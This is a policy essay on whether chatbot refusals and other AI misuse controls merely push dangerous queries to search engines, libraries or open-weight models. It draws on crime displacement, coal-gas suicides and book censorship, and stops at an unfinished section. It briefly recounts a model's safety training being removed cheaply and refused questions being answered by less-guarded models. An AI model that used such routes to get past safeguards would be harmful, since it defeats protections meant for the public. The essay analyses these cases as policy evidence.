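# Do Controls on AI Misuse Push Dangerous Information-Seeking to Older Channels?

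## The claim that restricted information is available elsewhere

AI companies build their chatbots to withhold help with weapons, attacks and self-harm, so someone who asks ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini how to make a bomb will usually get a refusal. That person can still use a search engine, a web forum or a public library, and may well find the information there. Critics of the restrictions conclude that they achieve little, because people who want dangerous information will get it elsewhere. Defenders answer that a chatbot, unlike these older sources, combines scattered facts into one plan, fits the plan to the user's circumstances and keeps answering questions when something goes wrong.

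The dispute over restricting dangerous information predates chatbots. In the spring of 1995, weeks after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein pushed to outlaw bomb recipes on the internet, and Congress passed a narrow ban later in the decade. According to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023), the law had little effect. At a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023, Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said that his team had spent $800 and a few hours removing the safety controls from Llama 2, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download, and that it then gave instructions for a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that anyone could find that information on the internet, according to two people familiar with the meeting whose account appeared in the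 Press Herald.

AI companies that restrict their chatbots also use Zuckerberg's argument when a restriction fails. When Florida opened a criminal inquiry into ChatGPT's part in a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given "information that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet", as Fortune (2026) reported. Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the attack, disagreed in a statement that PBS quoted: "OpenAI knew this would happen." The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that Google said much the same as OpenAI about transcripts in which its Gemini model had discussed biological threats to livestock. A company can consistently hold that its filters are worth having and that a particular answer they missed did no harm, but if the answer was harmless because it was publicly available,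 it is hard to explain why the filters should have caught it.

Academic critics have made this claim more carefully. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much downloadable models add to existing risk (the marginal risk) and found that there was too little research at the time to tell. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, objects to limiting access to AI on grounds of liberty. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, he compared doing so for security reasons with limiting the printing press in the fifteenth century (transcribed in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*).

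*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, gives the fullest reply to this claim. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes and sells the AI model Claude. He recalls sceptics saying in 2023 that everything needed for a biological weapon was already on Google. He says this was never true, because genomes are freely available but certain key steps and much of the practical know-how are not. He worries more about interactive help over weeks or months, like the help a support line gives someone who cannot fix a computer. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested to him that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company hired to test a chatbot, told The New York Times that it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". A search engine seldom does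 that for a user who does not know what to type. The research institute RAND concluded in 2025 that models released the year before could "meaningfully contribute to biological weapons development" by guiding lay people through the process, in a passage quoted by Futurism's *Bug Tester*.

Some sceptics make a different argument from Zuckerberg's. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union, told Semafor that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and can hardly write down. If she is right, a refusal may prevent little harm even when nobody looks elsewhere, because the answer would not have helped the person much. Rocco Casagrande, whose firm spent more than 150 hours testing Claude for Anthropic, disagreed in the same article and found the models "a lot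 more capable than I thought they would be".

For a restriction merely to move harm elsewhere, the information must be in a library, and the person the restriction stops must go there, find the right book, understand it and act on it. Zuckerberg's retort, true or false, addresses only the first condition.

### What the controls reach

The main AI misuse controls, meaning the rules and technical measures that stop an AI system from helping with harm, each have different limits. Developers train refusals into the model itself, so the refusals remain wherever the model is run, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that people who hold a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) can train them away. Input and output filters are separate programs that scan what users ask and what the model writes. They catch some of what refusals miss, but they cover only traffic that passes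 through the model's operator, and Amodei puts their cost at close to 5% of the expense of running some models. Account bans respond to a person's whole pattern of use and can end a long project, but they require a company to judge the person's purpose, which it may be unable to do. Anthropic shut down several scientists' work in 2026 without establishing whether it was legitimate, as Volz reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Withholding a model, or giving it only to approved users, as the geneticist Kevin Esvelt proposes for a wider range of biological information, shuts out both attackers and honest researchers and does nothing about models already in circulation. Legal duties can bind companies that would not act voluntarily, but only where the law applies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act chiefly demand transparency from large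 developers, and Amodei noted in January 2026 that nothing obliged a company to keep its filters.

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all told government investigators they use several layers of safeguards. The strictest layers can be narrow by design. Anthropic aimed the protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 at certain tasks in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons development, and described the step as a precaution. None of a company's layers restricts search engines, forums, printed books or other companies' models.

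### The terms of the dispute

A *channel* is any means of getting information, such as a chatbot, a search engine, a forum or a printed book. *Displacement* is harmful activity that moves from one channel to another because of a control on the first. The critics' claim is about displacement from chatbots to older channels, and it depends most on the *switching share*, the fraction of blocked people who then try an older channel.

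*Sideways displacement* is movement from a guarded AI system to a less guarded one. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) gives an innocent example. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, on biosecurity grounds, to answer a question about preparing clinical samples for genetic analysis. An earlier Claude answered it, as did four leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The whole comparison cost $4.59. One harmless question is a small sample and doesn't show how those models would treat a request for a weapon, but it does show how cheap a sideways move can be. The supply of open-weight models is also growing. Meta announced in August 2026 that it would resume releasing some of its own, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). The less guarded system can even belong to the same company. When New York Times reporters asked Claude about a crop disease, it refused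 to answer and suggested continuing with an earlier version, which did discuss the subject. Anthropic said it had arranged this on purpose, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information.

*Friction* is the time, effort, skill or money needed to use a channel. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the U.S. Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the information its testers drew from four chatbots was not new, but that the chatbots assembled it in hours rather than weeks or months. *Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with AI than with a stated alternative, called the *baseline*. Amodei's doubling or tripling is a figure for uplift, so its meaning depends on whether the people without AI had a good search engine or nothing.

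The *net effect* of a control is the harm it prevents on its own channel minus the harm that reappears elsewhere. In an invented example, a control blocks 100 people, each of whom would have caused the same amount of harm with the chatbot's help. Sixty give up. Thirty try older channels, so the switching share is 30%, and six of them succeed. Ten find a less guarded AI, and eight of them succeed. Harm reappears in 14 cases, so the net effect is 86 cases prevented. If all 100 people turned to older channels instead and 20 succeeded, the switching share would be 100%, but the control would still prevent 80 cases. A control can therefore still prevent harm when everybody switches. It would do net damage only if more harm reappeared than it had prevented, for instance because people had moved somewhere nobody was watching.

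### What a blocked person does next

The same example contains the four outcomes that matter for a person whom a chatbot turns away.

How the chatbot refuses could affect whether the person gives up. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive refusals, distinguishes a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to safer material and "partial compliance", a deliberately vague answer that hides the fact that something has been left out. Someone who receives the vague answer may not realise that there is more to look for, whereas a refusal with reasons confirms that the missing material is dangerous, and so worth finding for someone who intends harm. This is a guess about behaviour, and a study of perceptions cannot settle it.

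Critics expect the person to switch to an older channel and get what they wanted there. That depends on the older channels staying as good as they were, and they may not. In the speech Belshaw transcribed, LeCun said that people now put their questions to an assistant and "certainly don't go to libraries anymore". *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of chatbots that decline to help people get around unjust rules, raises the possibility that the shared archive of questions and answers will stop growing as users leave public forums for private chats. Old posts and printed books would survive, but new answers from other people, the nearest thing a forum has to a chatbot's troubleshooting, would become scarcer.

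The person may switch to a less guarded AI and succeed, in which case the control has only delayed them slightly and the original company can no longer monitor them. This is a serious objection to restrictions by a single company, and it would apply even if no dangerous information had ever been published in books.

The person may instead switch to older sources and fail. They may find fragments and be unable to tell which are correct, or find a correct text and be unable to carry it out. In an interview with The New York Times, Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, compared making a virus to reassembling a Swiss watch. Defenders of AI controls are counting on this kind of failure, and the short version of the critics' argument omits it.

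### Who is asking

Which of these outcomes applies to a person must depend on who they are. Kapoor and colleagues ask researchers who study misuse to identify the likely attackers and their resources, since a lone hacker and a state-backed team will use different methods.

A small obstacle is most likely to stop an impulsive person in crisis, whose impulse may pass before they find the information elsewhere. For such a person, encouragement may also be more dangerous than information. SAN's *Florida suspects ChatGPT had a hand in the deadly FSU shooting* mentions a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a teenager to commit suicide, and a search engine or a reference book is far less likely than a chatbot to encourage someone. The claim that the same thing is available elsewhere may therefore be false for this person, even if they could find every fact without a chatbot.

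Curious novices may ask because they are writing a novel or have just watched the news. Many will drop the subject after a refusal and some will look it up elsewhere, but hardly any would have hurt anyone. Their searches raise the share of people who switch to other sources but add almost nothing to the harm done through those sources, so counting searches after a refusal could badly overstate how much harm is displaced.

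A determined attacker acting alone will probably switch to older channels, but the attempt may still fail. Amodei argues that few people have both the wish to kill many people and the ability to do it, because the training takes discipline and gives people a good deal to lose. He fears that AI will give the ability to those who have only the wish. He also concedes that a process lasting months may demand more patience than most such people have, even with an AI to guide them, and calls this the best objection to his view. If so, making the information harder to get could stop many of them. It would do less against ideologically committed terrorists, who, the essay notes, often put in great time and effort.

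An organised group has the money, people and time to try every channel at once. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 without help from a chatbot. Even so, some specialists, including Palacios and the bioweapons expert Jens Kuhn, worry most about people with skill, so controls on AI may matter more for such groups than this case suggests. Kuhn told The New York Times that logistical advice from chatbots could help skilled biologists refine a plan, since turning a virus into a weapon is often harder for them than making it. Amodei's argument implies that controls do most good against the unskilled, while Kuhn's implies that they also withhold useful help from people who could have managed the basic science alone. Both may be right about different stages of the work.

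### Which evidence bears on which outcome

No single kind of study covers all four outcomes. Natural experiments, which compare people affected by an outside event, such as a ban in one place, with people who were not, are the best guide to how many give up and how many move to another channel. However, few users of a blocked website or banned community were looking for a weapon. Researchers could measure the share who switch directly from chatbot and search records if they could follow the same person from one to the other. Experiments that give some volunteers AI and others only the internet provide evidence on switching and failing, because the internet group stands in for people whom a chatbot has refused. But the volunteers lack an attacker's motive and may quit sooner. Police and court files on known plots show what determined attackers and groups consulted, but they rarely cover people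 who dropped the idea after a refusal. Sideways displacement is the hardest to observe because, as Kapoor and colleagues explain, developers of open-weight models do not by default see how people use them, least of all on a user's own machine. The company that issued the refusal cannot distinguish a person who gave up from one who carried on with a downloaded model, since the questions stop in both cases.

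## Why a control on one channel can move harm or remove it

Economists, criminologists and suicide researchers have studied what people do when a control blocks them. Their records are far better than an AI company's because governments register cars and doctors certify deaths. Some of the controls they studied made matters worse for years, while another was followed by a fall of about a third in a country's suicides.

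### Strict with the new, lenient with the old

Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, argued that American law is harder on new dangers than on old ones, a case he had made at length earlier that year in "The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation". A company that wants to sell a new drug or pesticide must first show that it is safe, and the agency can reject it simply because too little is known about it. For a hazard already in use, the agency must show a significant risk and usually has to consider costs. Huber attributed the difference mainly to politics. People who would have benefited from a product that never reached the market don't know what they missed, while people who make or use an existing product know what a rule would cost them.

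This double standard can do damage because most new products replace something. Huber wrote that whether a ban raises or lowers the total risk "depends entirely on what is left behind". The Food and Drug Administration once banned a type of plastic bottle because traces of a carcinogen leached into the drink. It had no legal power to compare that risk with the risk of glass bottles, whose explosions had caused tens of thousands of injuries a year before plastic arrived. The United States banned one artificial sweetener, cyclamate, and kept another, saccharin, while Canada did the reverse, so one of the two countries had presumably kept the more harmful one.

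Critics of AI misuse controls apply Huber's argument to information. Developers test a new model for dangerous abilities before release and train it to refuse suspicious requests, without waiting for anyone to get hurt, but nobody takes such precautions with a chemistry textbook. Huber wanted a single agency to judge each product against the ones it would replace. Kapoor and colleagues ask for much the same comparison when they call on researchers to measure marginal risk.

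The economist Howard Gruenspecht looked for the effect in cars. Strict emission standards raise the price of new cars, so some drivers keep their older, more polluting ones longer. In 1982 he estimated how sensitive sales and scrapping were to price, and applied the results to the American standards of 1981. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, reports his findings that the standards cut new-car sales by 2% to 5% over five years and raised carbon monoxide emissions by about 1% for the first four. Hydrocarbon emissions rose by up to 2%, while nitrogen oxides fell from the start. By 1990 carbon monoxide was 4.5% and hydrocarbons 15% below the level expected without the standards. Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, later estimated that 13% to 16% of the savings expected from fuel-economy standards are lost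 through the used-car market, which leaves most of the savings in place.

Power plants last longer than cars, so rules that favour old plants distort choices for longer. Since the 1970s American clean-air law has required costly pollution controls on new coal plants while exempting those already built, which economists call new-source bias. Bialek, Gregory and colleagues (2022), in *Still your grandfather's boiler*, calculated that thirty years later the exemption still raised an old boiler's chance of surviving another year by 1.5 percentage points and kept it running about 800 extra hours a year. They also estimated that the exempt boilers would have emitted a third less if the rules had covered them. This does not show that having no rule would have been cleaner, and the evidence on total pollution is mixed. One study in Stavins's survey found that regulation had increased the age of plants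 by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983, but mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, a study of the same exemption, found that tougher enforcement reduced investment in old plants, with no discernible change in their emissions.

The analogy with information fails on the point the critics most need, that the old option is the more harmful one. Huber believed that new technologies are "almost uniformly safer than the old ones they replace", and Gruenspecht's result depends on old cars being dirtier. Companies restrict chatbots because they suspect the new channel is more dangerous. If they are right, sending people back to the old channel is an improvement. Demand also differs, because a driver who puts off buying a new car still drives to work, whereas someone refused by a chatbot can drop the project. One difference does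 favour the critics. Gruenspecht's extra pollution faded because old cars are eventually scrapped, but scanned manuals don't wear out.

### What blocked offenders do

The rational-choice view of crime, which Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke developed in the 1980s, offers an explanation of why some offenders give up when a control blocks them. It holds that offenders weigh effort, risk and reward, often hastily and with poor information. After a control removes one opportunity, the next best has to be worth the extra trouble, and often it isn't. The rival view is that offenders have a fixed drive to offend and will find a way around any obstacle. If that were true, the switching share would always be close to 100%.

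Interviews with burglars do not support the rival view. When Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright asked burglars in the 1980s what they did after something stopped them, 43% said they would look for another target. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists five ways an offender can adapt: changing the time, place, target, method or type of crime. Leaving a chatbot for a library is closest to a change of method, which criminologists call tactical displacement. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit, for instance by improving security. The evaluators had checked for displacement 572 times. They observed it in 26% of those checks and observed the opposite in 27%, a *diffusion of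 benefits* in which crime also fell among targets the project had not protected.

These figures are weaker evidence about chatbots than they seem. The 26% is the share of checks that found some displacement, not the share of offenders who moved. The results in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* are also less encouraging for changes of method than for changes of place. Evaluators looked for displacement to other places 272 times and found it in 23% of cases, with benefits spreading in 37%. They looked for changes of method only 49 times and found displacement in 22% of cases, with benefits spreading in 12%. According to the guide, some displacement is undetectable because offenders move to places or crimes for which nobody has data. However, 13 of the studies allowed a comparison of sizes, and they showed that when crime moved to nearby areas, the increase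 there was on average smaller than the reduction the project had achieved.

According to the guide, displacement depends on how motivated offenders are, how familiar they are with the alternatives and how close those alternatives are. A casual shoplifter won't cross town to a less guarded supermarket, but someone stealing to pay for an addiction may. Someone refused by a chatbot can open a search engine in another tab and has probably used one for years, so a second attempt is much more likely than in street crime. That familiarity stops helping when the search turns up a technical paper they can't follow. Displaced attempts could therefore be common but rarely lead to harm.

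A control on one channel might also reduce harm on others. Offenders often overestimate how far a new police measure reaches. Similarly, someone refused by one chatbot may assume that other chatbots will refuse too, or that the company has reported the request, and may avoid search engines as a result. This is conjecture, but it follows from the same theory, and critics of AI controls seldom consider it.

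### The coal-gas case

Suicide seems a hard test of the idea that small obstacles matter, since few acts seem more determined. British homes once used gas made from coal, which contained carbon monoxide, and in 1963 domestic gas accounted for 40% of suicides in England and Wales. Over the following years, the industry removed the carbon monoxide. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clark and Mayhew, 1988) reports that annual suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides rose in most other European countries. Roughly 2,300 gas suicides a year had all but disappeared and the total had fallen by about 2,000, so suicides by other methods can have replaced only a small part of them.

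Clark and Mayhew's conclusion that blocking an opportunity does not cause displacement, even when the act is deeply motivated, is a little too strong. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, had already found that suicides by other means were generally rising, markedly in some groups, with signs of compensation among people of certain ages and sexes. Kreitman still thought the cause of the fall in gas suicides was simply the fall in carbon monoxide, because gas suicides followed it in every group, and doubted that psychiatric services or charities could have produced the decline.

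Total suicides rose in some other countries after gas became safer. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021), a review of 62 studies from 26 countries, reports increases of 31% in the Netherlands, 34% in Belgium and 12% in West Germany over the periods studied. Displacement from gas cannot explain most of the increase in suicides by other methods in Belgium or the Netherlands. In Belgium, gas suicides fell by about 0.6 per 100,000 people while suicides by other methods rose by about 5.9. Even if everyone kept from using gas had switched to another method, they would account for only a tenth of that rise. In the Netherlands they would account for at most two-fifths. Gas had made up over 40% of suicides in England and Wales but only about 4% in Belgium, so any lives saved by safer gas would barely have changed Belgium's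 total.

Lim and colleagues also compared changes across 29 restrictions on gas, pesticides, medicines and car exhaust. If people had fully switched methods, each fall in the restricted method would have been matched by an equal rise in the others, giving a slope of −1. The slope was −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.14. The comparison did not adjust for existing trends, so it cannot exclude some substitution in particular countries, but the result is hard to reconcile with full substitution.

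How much of this applies to chatbots is debatable. The gas industry removed the means itself from every home, and the alternatives took more planning or seemed more frightening. A chatbot's refusal withholds only a description of a means, and a similar description may be easy to find elsewhere. The gas case also concerns a crisis, which can pass in an hour, whereas a plot may last for months. Still, the gas case shows that not everyone with a serious purpose will look for a second route.

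### Friction and advertisement

The political scientist Margaret Roberts has applied similar reasoning to information. Her book *Censored* (2018), on the Chinese internet, separates censorship that frightens people from censorship that only slows them down, which she calls friction. Examples of friction include missing search results and pages that load slowly. Anyone determined can find a tool that gets around the block, but most people don't, because no single piece of news matters much to them and they may never learn that anything is missing. A censor can therefore keep most of the public from reading something without blocking it completely.

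Her argument is less reassuring about violence than about news. A government can stop a story from spreading even if the most interested few per cent of readers still find it, but those few per cent are the people who worry a company trying to prevent an attack. Friction could still work on them if it accumulates, since each obstacle in a project is another chance to give up or make a mistake. But a large drop in the number of people reading dangerous material would not by itself show a comparable drop in danger.

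An older idea is that banning something draws attention to it. The psychologist Jack Brehm argued in the 1960s that people want a thing more when someone takes away their freedom to have it. The best-known example is from 2003, when the singer Barbra Streisand sued over an aerial photograph of her house. Only a handful of people had downloaded the picture before the lawsuit, but more than 400,000 visited the site hosting it in the following month. Roberts acknowledges this reaction and argues that friction works best when people do not notice it.

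A chatbot's refusal is obvious to the user, which is a drawback on this theory. But the refusal is private, and the one person who learns from it that a subject is sensitive had already raised that subject. Streisand's lawsuit, by contrast, drew the attention of many people who had never heard of the photograph. A refusal may make the user more interested, but it won't attract many others unless it becomes news.

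### The fraction of harm averted

A simple formula combines these arguments. Suppose a group of people would cause total harm *H* using an unrestricted chatbot, and a control then blocks all of them. Let *U*, the uplift, be their success rate with AI divided by their success rate on an older channel. Let *s* be the switching share and *w* the share who reach an equally capable unguarded AI.

- People who reach the unguarded AI still cause *wH*.
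- People who switch to the older channel succeed 1/*U* times as often, so they cause *sH*/*U*.
- The rest give up and cause nothing.

The harm that remains is *H*(*w* + *s*/*U*), and the fraction averted is therefore

**1 − *w* − *s*/*U***

| Uplift (*U*) | Switching share (*s*) | Share reaching an unguarded AI (*w*) | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1.42 | 1 | 0 | about 30% |
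| 4.16 | 1 | 0 | 76% |
| 1.42 | 0.7 | 0.3 | about 21% |
| 4.16 | 0.7 | 0.3 | about 53% |

Nobody gives up in any of these rows, but the control is useless only in the first. The critics are right only if people succeed as often with the older channel as with AI, or if nearly all of them find an unguarded AI.

A control prevents less harm when the people it blocks switch to unguarded AI than when they switch to libraries. One person who reaches unguarded AI causes as much expected harm as *U* people who switch to an older channel, or about four people at an uplift of 4.16. If 30% of blocked people find an equally capable unguarded system, the control can avert at most 70% of the harm, however poor the older channels are.

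These percentages are illustrations. The values 1.42 and 4.16 come from experiments that compared novices using AI with novices using only the internet, the first on laboratory tasks and the second on test questions. An attack also takes materials, secrecy and nerve, so the ratio for a whole attack could be higher or lower. If AI raised the chance of success by a factor of 1.42 at each of four independent stages, the overall ratio would be about 4.1. Stages at which AI makes no difference, such as getting hold of a controlled substance, would leave the ratio unchanged but reduce the harm on both channels, so a control might avert 76% of a very small amount of harm.

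The formula also treats blocked people as interchangeable. Suppose that a tenth of them would have caused half the harm, and that this tenth all switch to older channels while everyone else gives up. If *s* is the share of people who switch, it is 0.1, and at an uplift of 1.42 the control seems to avert 93% of the harm. But weighting people by the harm they would have done raises *s* to 0.5, and the true figure is about 65%. If the dangerous tenth are also skilled enough to do nearly as well with books, the figure drops towards 50%. Any study that measures switching among ordinary users is therefore likely to overstate how much harm the control averts.

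### When a control backfires

The fraction averted is negative when *s*/*U* exceeds 1 − *w*. Since the shares cannot add up to more than 1, this requires an uplift below 1, which means the older channel works better than the AI. This could happen with a weak chatbot that confidently gives wrong instructions. A person who trusted it would fail, and a refusal might send that person to a correct textbook.

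Sri Lanka's pesticide rules show both outcomes. Between 2008 and 2011 the government phased out three of the most lethal products. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) reports that pesticide suicides halved between 2011 and 2015 and total suicides fell by 21%, while suicides by other methods rose by only 2%. In 2015 restrictions took effect on four much less toxic products, for reasons unrelated to poisoning. *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) followed 79,780 patients at ten hospitals. The death rate among pesticide patients fell by two-thirds after the first bans, then nearly doubled after the 2015 restrictions, to roughly 60% of its original level. The researchers suspect that people had switched to more toxic products. The study had no unaffected population for comparison,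 so the cause is uncertain, but the result is what Huber would have predicted from a rule that ignored which products would remain available.

A control on AI could also increase harm by moving people to channels where they are less likely to be caught. A chatbot's operator can read a conversation in which someone describes a plan, and can close the account or call the police. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company that answered dangerous questions would detect and stop 40% of the people who meant harm, while the authorities would stop 10% of those using older channels. An uplift of 1.42 would then be effectively 0.95 (1.42 × 0.6 ÷ 0.9), and if everyone switched, the control would increase harm by about 6%. But if even one person in ten gave up instead, harm would fall by 5%. At an uplift of 4.16, the control would avert 64% of the harm even if everyone switched.

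Older channels are not private, but some can make an attack harder to prevent. Search companies keep logs, and investigators read extremist forums and pose as members. In People v. Seymour (2023), Colorado's Supreme Court let prosecutors use the results of a warrant that had required Google to identify who had searched for a particular address before an arson attack there killed five people. The police consulted those records after the deaths. To prevent an attack, somebody must notice in time, and a few search terms reveal less about a person's purpose than a long conversation does. A book bought with cash leaves no log, and a model running on the attacker's own computer can leave one only on that computer.

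The visibility argument for answering and watching rather than refusing also has a flaw, because a company that refuses a request has still seen it. The company can investigate or report the person based on that request, and loses only what the person would have said next. Those later messages may be the most revealing, but to collect them the company would have to keep helping someone it suspected, and trust itself to step in before it had given enough help to cause harm.

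Losing the later conversation matters more when the person is suicidal. A chatbot that declines to discuss methods can keep talking, suggest a helpline and encourage the person to call a friend. If it only refuses, the person may go to a forum whose members encourage suicide, and may be in more danger there even without learning anything new. Search engines often display a helpline above their results, but a printed book may not include one. A company can keep the control and reduce this risk by having the chatbot withhold the method but continue the conversation.

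## What the history of banned books and manuals shows

Churches and governments spent centuries trying to control printed books, which were once a new technology and which critics of AI controls now treat as a channel nobody can close. The records of those attempts show fairly well whether banned texts became harder to get, but hardly anyone has measured whether the bans made people safer.

### The Catholic Index

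In 1544 the University of Paris issued the first formal list of books that Catholics must not print or read. Louvain, Venice and other cities followed, and the popes published their own lists from 1559. Historians call these lists the Index. In *Freedom of the Press?*, Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021) matched 2,118 condemned authors to a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed in Europe before 1651. They compared forbidden authors with permitted ones, before and after each list appeared, in cities within 500 kilometres of the issuing city. Before the Paris list, a city had a 2.3% chance of printing a given forbidden author in any one decade. The list cut that chance by 1.5 percentage points, or about two-thirds.

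That fraction is less reliable than it looks. In a 2023 draft of the same paper, Becker and colleagues also find a drop of 1.5 points but call it a 23% reduction, which implies a much higher starting chance, though the reduction is still given as two-thirds in a footnote. They conclude in both versions that the list worked.

Some printing did move. George Haven Putnam, who wrote a history of Church censorship in 1906, thought the Paris list had driven the book trade to Lyon, Montpellier and other towns where the Paris theologians could not enforce it, and had increased printing in Holland. But Lyon and much of Holland lie within 500 kilometres of Paris, so if the forbidden authors had simply found new printers there, Becker and colleagues should have seen little change overall. Instead, their main measure of these authors' printing fell outside France too, by 1.3 points compared with 2.1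 inside it. This measure records only whether a city printed an author at all, so it would fall even if the same number of books had come from fewer cities. The estimates for the number of editions also suggest a decline, but they are much less precise. Other lists had little effect abroad. The Munich list of 1582, for example, had a clear effect in Bavaria and almost none beyond it.

Writers adapted to censorship, as printers did. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, built a model of how Italian scholars chose their subjects between 1400 and 1750. In the model, the Church suppresses only 18% of the books that depart from its teaching, yet the share of authors writing such books falls from 52% to 29%. The average scholar's output, on a logarithmic scale, would have been 43% higher without censorship, and half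 of the loss came from people turning to permitted subjects. These figures are estimates from a model fitted to historical records, not direct counts, but they suggest that a control that misses most of its targets can still change what people attempt. The authors who switched to permitted subjects resemble people who give up after an AI refuses their request.

The Church saw heresy as the harm, but neither study measured how many people held heretical beliefs. The Index did not end Protestantism, though it may have slowed its spread. The researchers had better data on the possible side effects of censorship. In the 2021 paper, cities that raised the share of forbidden books among those they printed grew faster, with a typical difference of 7.5% in population by 1600. The 2023 draft omits that analysis and reports that more forbidden printing in one decade was followed by a slight increase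 in the number of notable people moving to the city in the next. Cities that defied the Church may have been attractive for other reasons, so neither result proves that censorship drove people away.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, prepared to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government asked a federal court to stop it, and on March 9 Judge Robert Warren did. Morland later recalled that early observers thought the government couldn't lose. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people, but he worried that it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner.

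People trying to show that the information wasn't secret then made it public. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed it. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway, according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia. Chuck Hansen, whom the magazine described as a nuclear hobbyist, wrote to another senator. In September the Madison Press Connection published a classified letter on nuclear weapons in full, and the Justice Department gave up the next day, as The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported. The Progressive ran Morland's article in November. According to the magazine's own account, *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the government also admitted that it had mistakenly declassified scores of documents at least as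 secret as the article and put them on public library shelves.

The lawsuit was meant to limit access by stopping one magazine from publishing, but it brought in several newspapers and a much larger audience. It had much less effect on safety. Eighteen years later, the US Department of Justice (1997) told Congress that it knew of no working nuclear device built from published information. It counted about 117 threats since 1970 to set off a nuclear device, roughly half of which included sketches or phrases from public sources, including thrillers. People who wanted a bomb lacked the material and the factories, so whether the secret got out made little difference to them. The case is therefore a poor guide to weapons for which the main obstacle is a lack of instructions.

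### Bomb manuals

William Powell was nineteen when he began *The Anarchist Cookbook*, a collection of weapon and drug instructions drawn largely from material in the New York Public Library. A commercial press published it in 1971. Powell later became a teacher, regretted the book and publicly asked for it to go out of print, but he did not own the copyright. It reportedly sold more than two million copies, and imitations and extracts spread online under similar names. The book's history in the United States therefore shows what happens without an effective control.

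The Justice Department's report, which Congress ordered after the Oklahoma City bombing, is the fullest official attempt to find out what manuals like this one had done. Staff found at least 50 publications in the Library of Congress that dealt largely with making bombs and similar weapons, and the FBI's explosives unit held another 48 "underground" titles, all easy to buy. Ordinary technical works, including a guide for road builders and a 1918 pamphlet on clearing rocks from farmland, also contained useful information. A bombing suspect in Kansas told investigators that he had copied his device from a *Reader's Digest* article about the murder of a judge.

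Online, a single website listed more than 110 texts. People on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, asked each other for recipes, and one request in August 1996 got a detailed reply the next day. The advice could be very bad. When another user complained that a posted recipe had nearly blown his arms off, someone blamed him and told him to stop whining.

The report describes many cases linking bomb-making instructions to harm, but it does not estimate how often such instructions lead to harm. Police found *The Anarchist Cookbook* at the home of a man who killed a judge. The FBI arrested a couple in Oklahoma who were following a manual and planned to bomb a civil rights organisation. Another bomber had consulted the *Cookbook* and similar texts in a police academy library. Between 1985 and June 1996, investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered instructions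 that suspects had taken from the internet. Two boys in Massachusetts, aged 11 and 14, burned themselves badly using a recipe they had found online.

The department concluded that such literature "may play a significant role" in helping people who meant to commit violence. Its evidence shows only that this is possible, because owning a manual doesn't show that the owner used it, as the report acknowledges, or that the owner couldn't have managed without it. If the *Cookbook* really sold two million copies, almost everyone who bought it hurt nobody. Bombing incidents in the United States rose almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, while manuals were becoming easier to find, but the FBI had not tried to connect the two trends. The department said it had "no empirical data on what percentage, if any" of the increase came from the information.

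### Hit Man

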